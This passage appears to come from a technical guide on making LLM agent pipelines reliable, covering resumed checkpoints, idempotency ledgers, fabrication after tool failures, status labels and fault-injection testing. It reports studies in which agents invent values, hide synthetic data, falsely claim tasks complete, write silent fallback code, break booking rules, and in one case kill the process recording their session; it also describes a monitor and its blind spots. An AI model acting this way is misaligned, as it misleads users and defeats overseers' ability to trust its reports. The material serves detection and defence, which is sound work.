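LangGraph had saved the edited decision but never used it, because it first looks for an earlier answer at that checkpoint. *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, another forum thread, describes the same lookup order in the JavaScript version. This rule means that sending the same answer twice gives the same result, but it also prevents anyone from changing an answer.

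Khan proves that no framework can correctly handle both accidental duplicates and deliberate repeats if requests carry no mark to distinguish them. Suppose "approve" arrives twice for the same checkpoint. The second copy may be a network duplicate, which should do nothing, or a person may want a second run. The request looks the same either way, so any fixed response is wrong in one of the cases. Khan's add-on for LangGraph can use an explicit flag to mark a new decision. Another setting lets only one process use each approval.

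By contrast, Khan found no repeated charge when a new process restored the saved session of an agent that had already charged a customer. The agent was built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, and Khan ran the test 40 times with each of two OpenAI models. The result is reassuring, but the test was easier because the session already contained the completed charge and nobody tried to change a decision. LangGraph also passed its simpler test, in which a person approved an action once.

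These behaviours can change between versions. The problem with edited decisions appeared in all five LangGraph releases that Khan tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, while two other faults appeared in the 1.1 series and were gone by 1.2.9. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20, released on November 5, added a strict resume mode that rejects stale answers. An error would be safer than a second action with the old value, but the notes don't specify whether the mode covers an edited answer sent to an earlier checkpoint. The entries from 1.2.20 to 1.2.24, released on November 20, list no fix for repeated work after a crash. Version 2 of pydantic-graph has dropped the persistence feature that Khan tested. A builder should repeat the crash and edited-answer tests on the version in use.

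### When the model takes another path

Durable workflow engines such as Temporal recover by rerunning the workflow's code from the start. When the code reaches a step that has already finished, the engine supplies the saved result. This works only if the code makes the same choices every time, so it can't read the clock, use random numbers or call a network service directly.

A language model breaks this rule because it may produce different outputs for the same prompt. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* therefore puts model and tool calls into separate units called activities. Once an activity has finished, the engine reuses its result instead of running it again. Like a LangGraph node, an activity that fails partway through restarts from the beginning, so a model call and the email it leads to should be in different activities.

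Wu and colleagues replayed each run three times with one model, DeepSeek-V4. After the restored checkpoint, 67.7% of runs took a different path in a way that could affect the task's outcome. This isn't a failure rate, because a different path can still lead to a correct result, but builders can't expect a resumed agent to take the same path as before.

Xu's idempotency keys depend on both the action's ID and the content of the request. If a model rewords an email after a crash, the key changes, and a service that compares only keys will treat it as a new email. The harness therefore has to resend the saved request instead of asking the model for another.

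After a crash, a pipeline may also approve an action it had rejected. Suppose a model rejects the email, but the process crashes before saving the verdict. When the run resumes, the model checks the same text again and may approve it. Saving each verdict as soon as it arrives makes this less likely.

For LangGraph, LangChain recommends wrapping random operations and outside actions in tasks so that a resumed run can reuse their saved results. In Khan's tests, this worked after a pause but not after the process died. By default, LlamaIndex lets developers decide when to save snapshots, but its *durable workflows* describes an optional link to DBOS, an engine that records each step in a database. DBOS passed all of Khan's tests, although it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an approval. Even with such an engine, if an outside action finishes just before a crash,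 preventing a repeat still requires an idempotency key or a check with the service.

### Deciding what to trust, redo or reconcile

A resumed run should deal with unfinished outside actions before it does anything else:

```
for entry in ledger.unfinished():
    status = service.look_up(entry)
    if status == "happened":
        ledger.finish(entry)
    elif status == "did not happen" or service.accepts_keys:
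        send_again(entry.request, entry.key)
    else:
        pause_and_ask_a_person(entry)

for step in run.steps:
    if step.acts_outside:
        if not ledger.finished(step.action_id):
            act(step)                  # ledger entry first, then the action
    elif not (step.has_result and still_valid(step)):
        redo(step)
```

The ledger must be separate from the checkpoint, or restoring an old checkpoint will erase the record of later actions. Because the harness writes each entry before it acts, an action with no entry never started and is safe to begin. If someone deliberately returns to an earlier decision to send a different email, that email is a new action and needs a new ID.

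For steps that only read or calculate, `still_valid` stands for the same checks that a cache needs. Redoing such a step usually takes little work, so the run can redo it whenever the saved result is in doubt.

A lookup can miss a recent change, so "did not happen" should mean that the action is still missing after the longest normal delay. Some services can't search by idempotency key. For an email, the harness can instead put the action's ID in a header and search the sent folder for it. If it is still unclear whether the action happened, the person deciding what to do next needs to see the saved request and when the run tried to send it.

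Suppose the pipeline crashed just after emailing the director a total of €450,000, and the exchange rate has since moved from 0.90 to 0.91. If the resumed run fetched the new rate first, it would calculate €455,000 and email the director a second, different total. If it checks the sent folder first, it finds the original email, marks it as finished and leaves the total at €450,000. If the email never went out and the mail server has no pending copy, the run can cancel the old entry and send the updated figure under a new ID, after the usual checks and approval.

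## Failed steps hidden by invented results, and how to make them visible

A ledger can show that the revenue email went out once, but not that the figure in it came from a real exchange rate. When a tool fails and the pipeline has no planned fallback, the agent sometimes invents a plausible value and continues. The email then looks complete, and the finance director can't tell from it or the log that a step failed.

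### Which faults lead to fabrication

The most detailed measurements of this behaviour come from RetryRealistic, the test environment Kaynar and colleagues built for the 2,100 faulted runs mentioned earlier. Agents work with real files, small databases and a local web server, and a program makes one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it, so an agent can still succeed after a fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the final answers against the known ones.

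| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When it missed the right answer, it fabricated about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek-V4. A builder therefore can't predict how a model will fail from its success rate.

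Fabrication rates also varied with the kind of fault. The table shows six of the nine kinds, and the rates for the other three were between 11% and 14%.

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
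| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

The 38.3% for partial data is probably too low, because in about a third of those runs the agent never made the targeted call or the fault had nothing to remove (for example, when the query returned a single row). Even DeepSeek-V4, the most honest of the four, fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model 3.8%, so most of the variation came from other factors, such as the task or chance. But Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found in *ToolRobustBench*, which tested seven models on 15,456 cases, that altered results were the main weakness and did more damage than altered requests, tool descriptions or running conditions.

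### Changing only what the tool returns

Different faults affect different tools and tasks, so the table can't prove that the content of a result causes fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the same call failed at the same point and only the reply varied. They used 27 tasks, with three runs per agent for each kind of reply.

| Reply | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
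|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 22.8% | 35.2% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| Statement that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

A clear statement that the data were unavailable led agents to fabricate less and answer correctly more often, presumably because they then looked for the data elsewhere. The share of honest failures hardly changed. The benefit depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

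Agents invented values more often after few retries than after many. When a fault didn't clear, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once invented values in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. This doesn't show that retrying makes an agent honest, since an obvious error encourages both a retry and an honest report.

In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them.

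Written reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice the problem. When the agents had to act without reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures.

### An honesty prompt and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. The other was a monitor, a second model that watches the agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews every step and can send advice, such as to stop retrying a permanent fault. It also checks the final answer:

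1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent received.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. The model checks whether the answer addresses the question.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once. The first three checks don't rely on a model's judgement because an earlier version that did was unreliable. In that version, the monitor judged whether an answer was fabricated, and of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

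| Remedy | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The honesty prompt adds almost no overhead and reduced fabrication most when errors were explicit. After a denied permission, for example, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. But the prompt doesn't help when the agent fails to detect a problem with its data.

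The monitor helped more overall, but it added about six model calls per run and rejected some correct answers. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

The monitor misses most truncated data for two reasons. First, it starts only after an error, and truncated data don't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Second, its checks on the final answer use the same data the agent received. In the earlier example of a sales query that returned half its rows, the agent and the monitor would both get $250,000, and only the ledger's order count would reveal the gap.

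### When there are no data at all

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents on research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The 33 scenarios cover 11 kinds of misconduct, and the agent could always quit and explain why. In one scenario, a sensor data file contained column headings but no readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that didn't exist, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule.

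The researchers judged 15.6% of 231 runs across seven models to be misconduct. The paper's headline figure of 34.2% also includes reports that used poor methods but were not dishonest. Every model committed misconduct, in between one scenario (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 12 (Kimi 2.5 Pro).

Yang and colleagues then tested the three scenarios with missing data more closely, running each model three times per scenario under two prompts. One prompt included instructions not to stop, ask questions or give up because of missing data, and the other left them out.

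| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 27 of 63 (42.9%) | 28 of 63 (44.4%) |
| Synthetic data, disclosed | 23 of 63 (36.5%) | 33 of 63 (52.4%) |
| Synthetic data, undisclosed | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The pressure hardly affected whether agents made up data, but it strongly affected whether they admitted it. Builders should therefore be wary of telling an agent never to stop, though removing that instruction doesn't stop agents from making up data. The milder prompt also applied some pressure, since it still asked for a full report and seems to have required figures.

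The paper's abstract states that all seven models generated synthetic data in the missing-data scenarios, but in the run-by-run results, GPT-5.2 never did under either prompt. With the pressure prompt, the other six models generated it in every run of two scenarios but in no run of the third, which supplied a week of real measurements.

### Disclosed and undisclosed substitutes

An undisclosed substitute is worse because the reader has no reason to doubt the result. But disclosure may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. A finance director who reads only the first line of an email would miss such a note.

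How useful a disclosed substitute is also depends on where it came from. The central bank's exchange rate is still a real rate, but a simulated sensor reading measures nothing, so readers who learn of it can only ignore the conclusion.

Agents also substitute data when nothing has failed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that run experiments and write research papers. In one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory replaced the dataset it had received with a synthetic one. The reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. In another run it used only part of the data. The papers it wrote from these two runs did not mention the changes. The other system, The AI Scientist v2, made similar changes in five runs and did not always disclose them.

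Such changes are hard to find in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Earth scientists Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four agent systems they built. After failed downloads, agents put random numbers in variables named like climate-model output. Early versions also published synthetic climate averages with high confidence and cited real but unrelated datasets. The project now forbids synthetic fallbacks, and a tool that can't reach its source has to return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

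In some incidents, nothing was invented, but a failure looked like a finding. A broken literature search reported "no relevant documents found" in every affected session, and the logs contained 28 identical errors. A search of disaster records for a coastal city prone to storm surges returned nothing because the source's location data had gaps, and a reader could mistake the empty result for low risk. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are, but they do show why a pipeline has to record "no result" and "zero" differently.

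### Tools that the agent never called

An agent can also invent a result without trying to get the real one. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The simulated tools returned values that differed from what a model might remember, so an answer from memory would be wrong. The models failed to make a valid call in 11.8% to 28.5% of cases. For all but one model, this was more common than calling the tool and ignoring the result.

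Not all of these cases are fabrications, since a model that makes no call might also respond with a statement such as "I don't know." But two other models made no valid calls, and some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. For one of these models, the software that reads its output may have missed genuine calls.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance. By a strict automatic test, the median model ignored 12.2% of the results there, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices remembered from training compete with the tool's figures. Exchange rates may cause the same problem, because models have seen many of them in training too.

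Model developers test for this kind of behaviour too. For its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated the deception tests it introduced with GPT-5, which included tasks with broken tools. It also tested whether the model used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, as OpenAI had seen GPT-5.1 Thinking do.

A harness can compare an agent's claims with the record of its tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call with a key that the model doesn't have, and a program checks the answer against the receipts. This check caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and it took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. A receipt proves what the tool returned but not that the result was complete, so an answer based on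 only half the orders would still pass.

The record has to show clearly which calls didn't finish. According to yurukusa (2026), an unofficial page about the coding agent Claude Code, users reported that the agent invented tool output when it made several calls at once and some were cancelled, leaving empty or missing results. These user reports are scattered, but as an easy precaution, the harness can write "cancelled, no result" instead of leaving a blank.

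### Fallbacks that coding agents write into programs

An agent that writes software can build invented results into the program, which keeps producing them after the agent has finished. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke gives the example of asking an agent to group a wiki's pages by topic with the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network. The agent will usually add a simpler fallback in case the method fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Someone who tries the program without reading the code may not know which method produced the groups. This is a particular problem for prototypes, because a test of a new idea may measure the fallback instead.

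DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found similar problems when it built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in 2025. One application was a diary with a button that summarised the day's entry. The agent used a placeholder instead of asking for a real API key, so the call to the language model failed, and the user saw the fixed text "Today was a good day…" instead of a summary. In another example, the program caught an error and wrote it to a console that only developers read, while the user's screen stayed on "Generating…".

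In the revenue pipeline, the generated code might look like this:

```
def get_rate():
    try:
        return rates.get("USD", "EUR")
    except Exception:
        return 0.92        # fallback
```

If the company's account with the rate service expires, the program converts sales of $500,000 to €460,000 whatever the true rate is. The harness can't retry the call or switch to the central bank's rate, because it receives an ordinary number and no error. If the key is a placeholder, the call to the rate service always fails, so every test of the program uses the constant exchange rate.

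Goedecke's best guess is that reinforcement learning causes the habit. The model tries many solutions during training and learns from those that succeed, and code with a fallback is more likely to succeed. Goedecke also considers a hidden instruction or a deliberate choice by the developers, but thinks these less likely. Yang and colleagues suggest a related cause for research agents, that training rewards finishing over stopping. Both explanations are plausible, and a test that checks only whether a program runs would reward a fallback. But neither source tested its explanation.

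Some users report that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times in the prompt helps. Checking the code is more dependable. Kuznetsov and colleagues run a program that rejects agent-written code that fills results with random numbers or fixed values, and it has caught real cases. A reviewer can also search for error handlers that return a constant, an empty list or sample data. Some of these are harmless, such as a grey outline in place of a missing profile picture. But if somebody will rely on a number, the function that produces it should pass any error on to the harness, which can then choose an approved fallback or stop.

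### Requiring the agent to report a failure

Agents are more honest when the prompt gives them a standard way to report that a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested this by asking questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, when the tool never returned a usable value. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of 688 cases, nearly always by presenting an invented or unusable value as the answer. It never did this when the tool returned an error status, but it gave a dishonest answer in 45.3% of cases when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

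The researchers then required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, and defined what counted as a failure. Dishonest answers fell to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The status line was less effective, but still helped, when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. None of the nine framework prompts they examined includes instructions for when a tool fails.

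A harness can read the status line with a simple text search. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, but it fabricated results in nearly half of the cases where it left the line out.

Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have got a perfect score, and nobody knows how often the line leads a model to reject good data. The faults were also easy to see. Truncated replies had lost the requested value, and only 3.5% of them led to dishonest answers with the ordinary prompt. In RetryRealistic, partial data often contained enough rows to produce a convincing total. A status line would probably help little there, for the same reason that the honesty prompt didn't help.

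### A status for every result

Agents handle a failure much better when the tool reports it, so the harness should use the checks described earlier to attach a status to each result as it arrives. The status then stays with the result through every later step.

| Status | Meaning | What the harness records with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The main source returned it during this run | Which checks it passed |
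| Stored | The pipeline reused an earlier result | Its age since the original fetch |
| Substitute | Another approved source supplied it | The reason for the switch |
| Partial | Some of the data didn't arrive | How much arrived, and how much should have |
| Missing | There is no usable value | The step that failed, and the error |

Each label also gives the source and date of the data. Invented values have no separate label because the pipeline treats them as missing. A query that correctly finds no orders is labeled "fresh", with a value of zero. To fill in the "partial" label, the harness needs a record of what it requested, what arrived and what the service dropped, which Kuznetsov and colleagues call a delivery manifest.

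When a step combines several results, it needs rules for combining their labels:

- If a required input is missing, the step's result is missing too, and the step doesn't run.
- Otherwise, the result inherits every note from its inputs. A single "worst" status would lose information, since a total can be partial and also use a substitute rate.
- The result takes the date of its oldest input.
- A check on a partial figure doesn't count as passed.
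- A note disappears only when the pipeline has fixed the problem, for example by fetching the missing rows.

In code, the first three rules are short:

```
def run_step(step, inputs):
    gaps = [i.name for i in inputs if i.status == "missing"]
    if gaps:
        return missing(step.name, because=gaps)
    return Result(
        value = step.calculate(inputs),
        notes = [n for i in inputs for n in i.notes],
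        date  = min(i.date for i in inputs))
```

The harness should write the labels, because a model that summarises several results may drop them. Caches and checkpoints need to store the labels along with the results.

The labels are unreliable if the checks behind them are incomplete. If nobody compares the number of orders with the ledger, a truncated sales total gets the label "fresh", which makes it more convincing than it would be with no label. The label should therefore list the checks that the result passed. Readers may also stop noticing notes that appear on every report, so the person who uses the figure can decide in advance which notes belong in the email and which only in the log. A note that a rate is ten minutes old, for example, probably belongs only in the log.

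### The labels in the revenue pipeline

Suppose the pipeline runs on Sunday, October 4. One of the search index's ten shards has failed, so 120 of the 1,200 orders are missing. The main exchange-rate service is also down, so the pipeline switches to the central bank, which last published a rate on Friday.

| Step | Value | Notes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales | $450,000 | Partial: 1,080 of 1,200 orders | October 4 |
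| Fetch rate | 0.88 | Substitute: central bank, main service down | October 2 |
| Convert | €396,000 | Partial; substitute rate | October 2 |
| Read previous total | €430,000 | Stored: from the July run | July 5 |
| Compare totals | None | Missing: needs a complete total | None |

Without labels, the comparison would show a fall of 8%, below the 20% threshold for sending a figure to a person, and the email would report revenue of €396,000. The finance director would conclude that sales had dropped. At the same exchange rate, the full $500,000 comes to €440,000, a rise of about 2%.

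With labels, the comparison doesn't count as passed, so the pipeline saves a draft and asks a person to look at it. Code fills in the figures and notes from a template:

> There is no revenue total for the third quarter yet. The 1,080 orders that arrived come to €396,000, converted at the central bank's October 2 rate of 0.88. Another 120 orders are missing because part of the sales index failed. The comparison with the second quarter did not run.

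The draft doesn't call €396,000 the quarter's revenue. A note at the bottom would be easier to write, but the wrong headline would stay in place, as it often did with the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests. If a model adds a covering note, the harness can check that every number in the note appears among the labelled results, much as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor does.

Suppose the person reruns the sales query an hour later and all 1,200 orders arrive. The "partial" note disappears, the conversion gives €440,000, and the comparison runs and passes. The rate service is still down, so the email goes out with one note, in the same sentence as the total: "€440,000, at the central bank's rate from October 2".

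## Testing the branches and watching them in use

The notes in that email come from code that runs only when something fails, so its bugs can stay hidden for months, as Gabrielson warned. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system. Testers therefore cause these faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection.

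### A test procedure

1. List every branch and every condition that skips a step, including the choices left to a model.
2. Prepare tasks with known answers, and test accounts for tools that send or change anything.
3. Run each task several times without faults.
4. Inject one fault at a chosen step, and confirm that it took effect.
5. Repeat with a fault that clears after one call, one that clears after several, and one that never clears.
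6. Compare the final answer and the outside effects with what should have happened.

For the revenue pipeline, part of the list might look like this:

| Injected fault | Correct ending |
|---|---|
| None | One email with €450,000 and no notes |
| The rate service times out once | The same email, after a retry |
| The rate service returns an error on every call | One email with €440,000 that names the central bank's rate |
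| Both rate services return errors | No total, and a message that the rate is missing |
| The sales query silently loses 120 orders | A draft for a person, and no email |
| The process dies just after sending | Exactly one email in the director's inbox |

A program between the agent and its tools can inject most of these faults, as MCP-Injector does. The fourth step matters because an agent may never call the broken tool. In Kraishan's tests, removing a tool affected only 71% of the trials meant to include that fault. Kraishan excluded the other trials because counting them as recoveries would have overstated how often the agents recovered.

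In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for judging the faults. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, agents reached the end state of a fault-free run in 59–60% of trials, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. Wrong values had little effect on the end state partly because a value that an agent only reads changes its report but not its actions. A test therefore has to grade both the report and the actions.

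The pipeline's checks should be tested too. In the agent system that Wu studied, 67 checks had passed for months without checking anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field and ran an empty string. Wu's team discovered the problem when it deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed.

If time is short, bad data from a tool is a good fault to test first. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent setups passed an average of 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data.

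### Counting three endings separately

A success rate combines honest failures with silent errors. Suppose two versions of a pipeline each go through 300 runs with faults, with these invented results:

| | Correct recovery | Honest failure | Silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 240 | 54 | 6 |
| Version B | 246 | 9 | 45 |

If a silent error does ten times the harm of a reported failure, version B does about four times as much harm as version A, equivalent to 459 reported failures against 114, even though it has the higher success rate, 82% against 80%. Needless stops in the fault-free runs need a separate count, because without one a pipeline that always stopped would appear to avoid silent errors with no drawback.

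An agent's own report can't reliably be used to tell failed runs from successful ones. In *CURA* (2026), 64 of 71 failed runs by an agent operating a computer ended with a claim that the task was complete. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents outdated notes on how to use their tools. Even with complete documentation available, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a message reporting the task as done, according to a simple keyword test. Among runs that first wrote a change in the outdated form, 94 of the 97 that read the record back succeeded, compared with one of the 184 that didn't.

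A run that gets the correct result can also cause damage or break rules. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its environment's installed packages and another that killed the process recording its session, in a run that still counted as solved. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a model flagged 32 airline-booking runs by GPT-5 that had received full marks. A review confirmed that 30 of them had broken the rules, for example by offering compensation the airline didn't allow.

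Recovery can mean several things, so a test report should distinguish avoiding an error, correcting it later and repairing its effects. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked changes to flight reservations while the tool still reported success. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. It later saw the unchanged reservation in 27 of these runs, and in 26 of the 27 it stopped claiming that the change had worked. Correcting the claim doesn't undo anything the agent or the customer did in the meantime.

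Using a model to grade such runs is risky. One model judge had a description of the fault, but in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had not relied on the fault, the judge reported that the agent had. Code that counts emails in a test inbox is more dependable, and a person can check a sample of whatever code can't grade.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The tests varied the wording of the request and the rate of faults, and ran each task twice to see whether the agent succeeded both times. Code graded the final state, for example by checking that a reservation was confirmed in the right passenger's name. The benchmark defines three fault profiles:

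| Profile | Calls with a fault | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow replies, empty replies |
| Medium | 17.5% | Timeouts, rate limits, partial replies, changed formats, old data |
| Heavy | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, lasting rate limits, partial replies, changed formats, cascading failures |

The experiments used only the medium profile and a setting without faults. They covered 1,280 runs with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rewording the request lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

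The effect of faults is less clear, because the paper's figures disagree. In one comparison, the drop was 7.5% for one type of agent and 10% for the other. But in a separate test with the same fault level, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs, almost the same as the 96.9% given for runs without faults. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, based on a test with 80 runs per condition in which rate limits caused five failures and a mixture of faults caused three.

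Gupta also compared ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step to review what went wrong before trying again. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that ReAct did better because its retry logic is simpler, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The result is weak evidence against self-reflection, especially for current models.

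Kaynar and colleagues note that ReliabilityBench, unlike their own test environment, doesn't grade fabrication. ReliabilityBench's failure counts therefore don't show how often an agent admitted failing.

### An orchestrator that diagnoses faults

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested whether diagnosing a fault before responding helps. Their orchestrator, the code that runs the steps and handles failures, retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed request and fetches outdated documents again. It makes a limited number of attempts, and a verifier checks the result.

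The main test used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and no live language model. It injected seven kinds of fault: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed formats, partial responses, outdated context and contradictory evidence. The chance of a fault at each tool step rose from 0% to 50%. A separate test, shown in the last column, covered outputs that were plausible but wrong.

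| Method | Success, 0–30% faults | Success, 40–50% faults | Silent errors with plausible wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 80.4% | 49.3% | 15.2% |
| Retry only | 98.4% | 86.7% | 14.6% |
| ReAct-style | 98.3% | 85.7% | 13.2% |
| Full replanning | 98.2% | 85.2% | 15.5% |
| Self-healing | 99.6% | 97.3% | 0% |

Diagnosis helped most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the self-healing version succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for retrying alone. With five attempts, the figures were 100% and 99.2%, so a builder who can allow five attempts would gain little from the self-healing version.

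No method made a silent error in the main test, because the orchestrator could detect all seven kinds of fault. Partial responses and outdated data are harder to detect in practice, because real services often return them without warning.

The 0% in the last column depends on the verifier, which used the benchmark's own criteria for a correct answer, and a live pipeline doesn't have those. None of the other methods had a verifier, and without its verifier the self-healing version made silent errors in 17.6% of runs, the highest rate of all. The result shows what a pipeline could achieve with a nearly perfect check, but it doesn't show how to build that check.

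Babu and Agrawal also ran a small test with a live model. All 90 runs succeeded, whichever of three methods handled the faults, so the test shows that the orchestrator works with a live model but not that it works better than the alternatives.

### What simulated faults leave out

Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that their simulated tools lack the delays, login problems and side effects of real services. Simulated faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. Kraishan's faults affected one call each and left the underlying data intact, whereas a real outage can take down several services at once, flood them with retries and leave an order partly updated.

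A small delay can also lengthen a run by more than the delay itself. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a one-second delay to the first model call in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average but only 14 seconds longer at the median, so a few slow runs raised the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. A test that replaces every tool with an instant simulation would not show this effect.

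Testers can inject only the faults they have thought of, which is the largest gap in this testing. Wu examined whether the system's existing audit could have caught 15 past incidents beforehand. It could have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit had no check for that type of problem. Checks added afterwards would block at least part of a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases. Replaying real incidents as injected faults is therefore a good way to prevent them from recurring, but it won't reveal new kinds of failure.

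### How many cases and how many runs

Suppose each step in a ten-step pipeline can work normally, use a fallback or be skipped. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which is too many to test. But only 10 × 2 = 20 of them have exactly one step that departs from normal, and 45 × 4 = 180 have exactly two. A builder can test the 20 first, then the 180.

Pairs of services that share a provider are worth testing early because they may fail together. So are pairs made up of a step and the check that should catch its errors. For example, a test could truncate a sales query while last quarter's total is unavailable for comparison. Testing the 180 pairs won't reveal a problem that needs three failures at once.

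Each case needs repeated runs because a model's behavior varies from run to run. If 300 independent runs with injected faults produce no silent errors, the 95% upper bound on the silent error rate is about 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule used for comparing two sources. One silent error would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The bound applies only to the faults tested, so it doesn't cover a stalled data feed if nobody injected one. If there were no silent errors but the fault took effect in only 71% of the 300 runs, the bound would be 1.4%.

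Runs of the same task aren't fully independent. If the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times, and every repeat ends the same way, they provide only as much information as ten runs. The upper bound is then about 26% (the 3/*n* rule is slightly too high for so few runs). Real tests fall between this case and full independence. In Kraishan's 374 trials, 58.8% of wrong values were noticed, but the trials reused 24 tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 45.7% to 71.2%. About 60 independent trials would have given an interval that wide. Adding tasks therefore usually provides more information than adding repeats.

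Running all 200 cases 300 times each would take 60,000 runs. A builder can save the long tests for branches where a silent error would do the most harm, and run the others a few times to find obvious mistakes.

### What to record and when to raise an alarm

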